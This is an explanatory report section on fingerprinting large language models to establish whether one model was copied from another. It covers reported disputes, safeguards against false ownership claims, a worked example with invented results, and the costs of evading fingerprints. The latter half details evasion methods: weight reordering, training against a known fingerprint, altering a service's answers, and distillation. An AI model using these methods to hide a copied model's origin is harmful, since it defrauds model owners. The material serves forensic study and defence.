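Yoon and colleagues present the match as evidence that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, but that assumes the derivation they set out to prove. Their confirmed examples were ordinary fine-tunes and one upcycled model. In the AWM test, the same fingerprint recognized only 30% of models with heavy continued pretraining. Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so a test comparing individual weights or hidden units, such as AWM or the gate-and-up test, would be much better evidence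 for either side.

In 2024, the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model that reads images, accused three developers in the United States of releasing a copy as Llama3-V. They reported that Llama3-V's code was their own with renamed variables. They also said that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, a skill they had taught their own model using unpublished scans, and that it made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes on private data are strong evidence of copying because an unrelated developer could not have trained on that data. The Llama3-V team first said it had borrowed only the tokenizer. The dispute ended when two of its members admitted the copying, apologized and withdrew the model.

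In June 2026, the Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI examined Rio-3.5-Open-397B, a model from Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company. In a public complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, 00INDEX, writing for Nex, said that Rio's weights were a weight-by-weight average of about 60% Nex's own model and 40% Alibaba's Qwen3.5. If a weight is 0.020 in Nex and 0.010 in Qwen, a 60:40 merge has 0.016. A separate training run might produce that value for one weight, but not the same 60:40 mix throughout the model.

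Gonçalves (2026) reported in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* that the city admitted an error. The revised description, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, acknowledges the merge but says that the finished model had further training and that staff had uploaded the wrong version. In *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), AkitaOnRails considers Nex's evidence strong but did not repeat the analysis. The article concludes that the evidence shows a serious failure of attribution but doesn't legally prove plagiarism.

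Weight comparisons can't resolve the US accusation that Moonshot used distillation to make Kimi K3. A model trained from its own random weights would pass an independence test whether or not it was distilled from another model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who objected that the accusers had shown no evidence.

### False ownership claims

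A dishonest accuser can exploit the fact that a match doesn't show which model was derived from the other. The accuser downloads someone else's model, fine-tunes it, and presents the result as an older private model that the victim must have copied. Every comparison of weights will correctly show that the two are related.

An accuser can also keep changing the test until an unrelated model matches. With 40 independent combinations of layers, inputs and scoring rules, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false match is 87%. The search that made Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 look alike under HuRef did this by choosing which tokens to use.

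An owner can guard against both suspicions by committing to the fingerprint before any dispute:

1. Before releasing the model, put its file hashes, the fingerprinting code, the probe inputs, the threshold and a long random string into one file.
2. Publish that file's SHA-256 digest somewhere with a reliable date, and keep the file private.
3. In a dispute, reveal the file so that anyone can recompute the digest.

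A matching digest shows that the owner fixed the test in advance. The random string stops others from working out the contents by guessing.

The claimant must commit to a fingerprint before the suspect model is released, because otherwise they could have made the "source" from the suspect. They must also commit to only one fingerprint for that model. Someone who secretly commits to a thousand can reveal whichever one happens to match, so a registry should show how many each owner has filed.

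Even an early commitment proves only that the owner had the model by that date, and a thief could register a stolen model first. Committing to checkpoints saved throughout training gives better protection, because someone who took a finished model wouldn't have its early checkpoints. A neutral examiner can also rerun a short stretch of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next.

### A worked case

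Suppose a company owns S, which it fine-tuned from a public base model, B. A rival publishes X, a smaller model stored at 4 bits, and claims to have trained it from scratch. The company believes X was made by merging S with at least one other model and pruning the result. The results below are invented, but the steps would suit a real case.

1. **Fix the questions.** There are two: whether X inherits weights from B, and whether it also contains changes found only in S. The rival may be allowed to use B, so a match with B alone wouldn't support the company's accusation. The examiner hashes all the files and records the methods and thresholds.

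2. **Make the weights comparable.** The examiner unpacks X's 4-bit codes into ordinary weights, runs the unpacked model to check that it works, and multiplies the normalization gains into the next matrices in every model.

3. **Screen.** TrFP is a good choice because it coped with pruning, quantization and merging. The examiner ranks an index of base models against X and keeps the top 20. B comes first, which justifies a closer look but proves nothing yet.

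4. **Prepare controls.** The examiner assembles 99 models unrelated to B, including some with its architecture and tokenizer, and prunes and quantizes them as X appears to have been. The examiner also makes a few merges from other fine-tuned versions of B and treats them the same way. If the tests miss these known descendants, a low score for X won't show that it is unrelated.

5. **Test descent from B.** AWM gives X and B a similarity of 58%, and the highest control scores 2%. Beating 99 controls gives a p-value of 1%, but the examiner chose B from 20 candidates, which could raise the chance of a false match to 20%. The gate-and-up test is more convincing. Comparing X's 24 layers with the 32 layers of all 20 candidates takes 15,360 comparisons, so to keep the overall risk near 1%, each match must score below 0.01/15,360, or about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. With B, 23 of X's layers pass, and they appear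 in B's order.

6. **Test whether S contributed.** The examiner removes from B and S the units and layers that X lacks, then estimates how much of S's fine-tuning is in X:

   *a* = (X − B)·(S − B) / |S − B|²

If X contains none of S's changes, *a* should be near 0. Rounding to 4 bits might add an error six times as large as those changes, but over a billion weights, an independent error of that size shifts *a* by only about 6/√10⁹, or 0.0002. The examiner finds that *a* is 0.40. Fine-tuned models can share some changes if their training data was similar, so the examiner repeats the calculation with ten other versions of B that were trained on the same kind of task. None of them gives a value of *a* above 0.03.

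7. **Establish the direction.** The company committed to S four months before X appeared. S also contains units that match B's and that X lacks, so nobody could have made S from the published X.

8. **Ask the rival for its records.** Checkpoints leading from random weights to X would contradict the match, and the examiner would have to explain the conflict before reporting. A license to use S would leave the match intact but change what it means. The rival provides neither.

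9. **Write the finding.** If step 5 had succeeded and step 6 had failed, the examiner would report descent from B and no evidence of S. If the known descendants in step 4 had scored like unrelated models, the result would be inconclusive. Here the finding could read:

> X inherits weights from B. The hidden units in 23 of X's 24 layers match B's, at a threshold corrected for all 15,360 comparisons. No proof guarantees this test's error rate, but AWM independently supports the result, with a score of 58% for X and no more than 2% for any of 99 unrelated models. X also contains about 40% of the changes that distinguish S from B, compared with at most 3% for ten similar models. The most likely explanation is that someone merged S with another descendant of B, then pruned and quantized the result. The weights do not show who did this or whether they had permission.

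## What deliberate evasion costs

Most of the modifications in published tests are ones developers make to get a more useful model, such as fine-tuning or pruning, and any damage to the fingerprint is a side effect. An adversary who wants to hide a model's origin can read the same papers as the examiner and look for the changes that damage the fingerprint most. Whether evasion is worthwhile then depends on how much computing and skill it takes and how much quality the copy loses. People copy a model to avoid paying for its training, so evasion is pointless if it costs about as much as training a new one, or if it ruins the copy.

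The table gives rough costs for a model like Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. The percentages are estimates, explained below.

| What the adversary does | Computing, as a share of the original training | Loss of quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the weights without changing the outputs | Almost none | None | Defeats direct comparison, but not methods built to ignore such changes |
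| Alters a service's answers | A little extra for each answer | Small | Defeats many query-only methods, but no weight comparison |
| Trains against one fingerprint | About 0.001% | Grows with the strength of the attack | Defeated TrFP on inputs the adversary knew, but not on private ones |
| Continues ordinary training | 25% to 35% | None, if the training is useful | Defeats some weight methods, but not AWM |
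| Trains a fresh network to imitate the original | From perhaps 13% to more than 100% | Depends on the amount of training | Defeats every weight comparison |

### Disguises that need no training

Reordering and the other function-preserving changes take minutes on an ordinary computer. They require some skill, because each change needs a matching one elsewhere in the model, but one person can write the software and share it. The changes don't reduce the model's performance. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the residual stream of OPT-1.3B to test SELF, no output score changed by more than 0.0001.

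Such a disguise defeats the weight cosine but not HuRef, SELF, AWM or TrFP, which are designed to ignore reordering. These methods depend on careful preparation, however. An examiner who doesn't multiply the normalization gains into the next matrices, for example, could miss a copy that took almost no effort to disguise.

An adversary can also move copied weights into a different architecture. Liu and colleagues point out in the FNF paper that this rules out most methods that expect two models to have the same structure. The rearranged model usually needs more training to work well again, and methods that match layers individually still work, as MDIR did with SOLAR-10.7B.

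### Ordinary training as a disguise

Continued training costs far more. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion additional tokens, equal to 25% of Llama 2's original training tokens, and Llemma on 700 billion, or 35%. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 18 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-Coder on another 5.5 trillion, or 31%. AWM still recognized all three derived models, so an adversary who paid for that much training would get a model that is better at programming or mathematics but would not hide its origin.

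SELF recognized them too, but by a smaller margin. It reports a match below a distance of 24, and Zhang and colleagues measured 20.98 for Qwen2.5-Coder. A 1.3-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama-2-7B was even closer to the threshold, at 23.25. Pruning at this scale leaves a much smaller model. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B by increasing amounts. At 25%, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, had passed 60 on a standard text collection. They consider that unacceptable because much older and simpler networks do better. The fingerprint distance was still below 24.

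AWM gives an adversary less leeway because unrelated pairs score so low that the adversary has to destroy almost all of the similarity. Even the heavily pruned Llama-3.2-1B kept enough to be recognized. But none of these modifications was designed to defeat AWM, and the main tests by Zeng and colleagues include no training meant to evade it.

### Training aimed at one fingerprint

Training aimed at a particular fingerprint is a harder test because the adversary can measure progress and keep training. Tang and colleagues tried this against TrFP, which compares how strongly each layer changes a model's hidden state. Their adversary knew the whole method except the owner's probe set, which was 200 texts from ToxiGen. The adversary therefore used 200 questions from TruthfulQA instead, and trained a copy to get a low TrFP score on them while still modeling language well.

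They ran the attack on Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps at three strengths, checking the results every 100 steps. Similarity on the adversary's own inputs quickly fell toward −1, the lowest possible score, but similarity on the owner's inputs stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout. Making the attack stronger soon stopped helping. For Falcon3-7B, doubling the strength from 5 to 10 barely lowered the score on the owner's inputs but substantially damaged the model's performance.

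The attack used little compute. If each step processed 16,000 tokens, the full run used 16 million, or 0.0008% of the tokens in Llama 2's original training. One data-center graphics card could process that many for a 7-billion-parameter model in under two hours. The failure on private inputs is therefore weak evidence of what an adversary with a large budget could achieve.

The result also calls for caution because TrFP's designers ran the test, and it covered only two fairly small models and one kind of attack. The adversary trained only a low-rank adapter, which limits how far the weights can move. The "private" texts came from a public dataset that the paper names as TrFP's default. The experiment therefore tested whether an attack on factual questions carries over to toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. An attack trained on texts more like the owner's would probably carry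 over better. Tang and colleagues say that TrFP's resistance to stronger attacks needs more study.

The extreme score on the known inputs could also expose the adversary. Unrelated models averaged about 0.25 on TrFP, so a score near −1 would be strange for a model actually trained from scratch. A more careful adversary could avoid such a score, but an examiner should still investigate unusually low scores as well as high ones.

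Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on SELF, which uses only the model's weights, so there is no probe set to keep secret. Their adversary knew everything about the method and trained Llama-2-7B to move its fingerprint away from the original. After nine steps, the model had deteriorated badly, but its fingerprint was still less than 17 from the original. In a second attack, the adversary tried to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. After 15 steps, perplexity had reached 4,071 on one text collection, but the fingerprint was still 6.1 from Llama 2's and 52.7 from Qwen's.

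These results, averaged over four random seeds, probably make SELF look more robust than it is. A model that breaks down within 15 steps suggests that the updates were too large, and an adversary who wanted a working model would make smaller ones over a longer run. Both attacks also started from an unmodified Llama 2, at a distance of zero, whereas an adversary could start from a heavily trained or pruned copy already close to the threshold. The earlier experiment with HuRef's weight cosine has the same weakness.

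### Why a secret probe set helps

An adversary who knows the 200 probe inputs only has to train the model to process those inputs differently, and the model can still behave normally on everything else. Without knowing the inputs, the adversary has to change how the layers process text in general, and the model's performance depends on that processing. This would explain why stronger attacks on TrFP harmed performance more than they lowered the private score.

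Secrecy should also help methods that use only a model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which picks random pairs of tokens and searches for a prompt that makes the source model slightly prefer one of each pair as its first word. The examiner then checks whether the suspect has the same preferences. Because each preference is slight, an unrelated model is unlikely to share them all. But it also means that an adversary who knew the prompts could probably train a copy to reverse the preferences with little effect on anything else. Without the prompts, the adversary wouldn't know which preferences to change.

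Keeping inputs secret is easy for one owner with one suspect and much harder for a public registry. If 50 examiners hold the same probe set and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Using the probe set as evidence also exposes it, because the accused can reasonably ask to see the inputs and repeat the test.

After a leak, a registry would have to recompute every stored fingerprint with new inputs, because fingerprints are comparable only if they come from the same inputs. At about 11 seconds per model, the rate Shao and colleagues measured for REEF, redoing an index of 11,000 base models would take 34 hours on one machine, not counting downloads. Giving each examiner a separate set of inputs would limit the damage. For TrFP, a pool of 10,000 texts would provide 50 separate sets of 200. The registry would then have to store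 50 fingerprints for every model, which for Llama-2-7B comes to less than 4 MiB.

An examiner with access to the weights can avoid most of this. Once the suspect's weights are public, the adversary can't change the published copy, so the examiner can then choose the inputs by a public random draw from a large text collection. This way, nobody has to keep the inputs secret, and the accuser can't pick ones that favor the accusation. The adversary could still have trained against the whole collection, which would be harder than training against 200 known texts, though these papers don't test how much harder.

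An examiner with query access can do the equivalent by writing new questions during the examination. *AdaptPrint* does this by asking direct questions, then having the model continue text, and finally asking follow-up questions based on the replies. No fixed list of questions can leak, but an operator can still interfere with the answers.

### When the adversary controls the answers

An adversary who runs the model as a service doesn't have to change its weights to evade recognition. The operator sees every question before it reaches the model and can change every answer before the examiner sees it. The operator can also have a different model answer, and an examiner who sees only text can't rule that out.

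Crude interference has little effect. Shao and colleagues tried rewording incoming questions with a smaller model and adding random noise to the output scores. The AUC of each of the four query-only methods changed by at most 0.03 compared with instruction-tuned models running normally. However, these methods were already so unreliable that their AUC had little room to fall.

Attacks designed around a fingerprinting method's weaknesses are much more effective. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models highly useful. The main drawback for the operator may be delay. Shao and colleagues say that no existing attack is both fast and highly effective, and they consider the subject underexplored.

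Hu and colleagues found that the derived models LLMPrint missed usually did much worse on standard tests than before they were modified. This is reassuring about ordinary modifications, since a model changed enough to escape detection is often a worse model. The finding doesn't apply to an operator who edits the model's answers and leaves the model itself unchanged.

The practical response is to get the weights. SELF assumes that a trusted examiner receives temporary access to both models during an investigation. The operator then no longer controls the evidence, provided the operator hands over the model the service actually runs.

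### Starting again with a fresh network

An adversary can escape every weight comparison by training a new network from random weights to imitate the original, because the new network inherits none of the original's weights. The papers on fingerprinting don't estimate how much computation this takes, but a standard rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and running it on the same tokens takes about 2*ND*.

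For Llama-2-7B and its 2 trillion tokens, training comes to about 8 × 10²² operations. Meta reported 184,320 hours on A100 graphics cards, which would cost about $370,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. In distillation, the adversary trains the student and also runs the teacher on every token. If the two are the same size, the cost per token is 8*N* instead of 6*N*, a third more than ordinary training. Distillation therefore saves computing only if the student needs less than three-quarters of the original tokens:

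| Tokens the student sees, compared with the original | Computing, compared with the original | Cost for Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | $49,000 |
| 25% | 33% | $123,000 |
| 75% | 100% | $370,000 |
| 100% | 133% | $490,000 |

The main uncertainty is how many tokens a student needs to match its teacher. The 10% row is an optimistic assumption. Google trained Gemma-2-2B from scratch on a larger model's output probabilities and used 2 trillion tokens, the same number used to train Llama-2-7B. An adversary who accepts a weaker or more specialized model could spend much less. The table also leaves out the cost of collecting the text, failed runs and staff who can train a model from scratch. On the other hand, the adversary doesn't have to repeat the original developer's research.

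Ordinary training makes little sense as a disguise, given how much compute it takes. Code Llama and Llemma took 25% to 35% of the original training compute, and AWM still recognized them. A similar amount of compute would train a student model from scratch on about a quarter of the original tokens.

Calling a copy "distilled" takes less effort, but a weight comparison can still reveal it. Zhang and colleagues found that three of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models were within a SELF distance of 5 from the Qwen and Llama models they started from.

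### Whether several fingerprints raise the price

Using several fingerprints should help most when different changes defeat each one. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by its refusal vectors, the patterns in its activations linked to declining harmful requests. The paper reports that this works after quantization, fine-tuning and merging but is vulnerable to changes that break the model's safety training. SELF does not have this weakness. It gave a version of Qwen2.5-7B with its refusals removed a distance of 0.633 from the base model, the same as for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, apparently because the edit did not change the queries and keys that SELF reads.

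The attack on TrFP suggests that TrFP and AWM would be another useful pair. The attack trained only a small adapter, and adapters normally leave weight fingerprints almost unchanged, so AWM would probably have recognized the copies that evaded TrFP on known inputs. Tang and colleagues didn't test AWM on those copies.

Using several fingerprints makes evasion harder only if the examiner investigates a model when any one of them matches. If all of them had to match, an adversary would need to defeat only one. But investigating every match also produces more false positives. Five methods with a 1% false positive rate each could together flag up to 5% of unrelated models. Keeping the total to 1% means setting each method's rate to 0.2%, and calibrating that takes far more unrelated pairs than the 90 in the AWM test.

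The effort needed to defeat each method doesn't necessarily add up, either. Suppose an adversary has a 30% chance of defeating each of three methods. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of defeating all three is 2.7%, but if one change defeats them all, it is still 30%. SELF and AWM both rely on queries and keys, so damage to those matrices could weaken both. AWM, the gate-and-up test and TrFP are more varied because they use attention weights, feed-forward weights and activations. Running all three takes the examiner little effort, but a single training run that defeats them all would have to change much more of the model.

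That last step is an argument rather than a test result. *Who Built This Model?* showed that combining the size and direction of weight matrices distinguishes more kinds of relationship, but it studied ordinary models, not disguised ones. Shao and colleagues propose hybrid fingerprints for query access as future work. None of these papers reports an adversary training against several fingerprints at once, so it is not known how much harder a combination would be to defeat.
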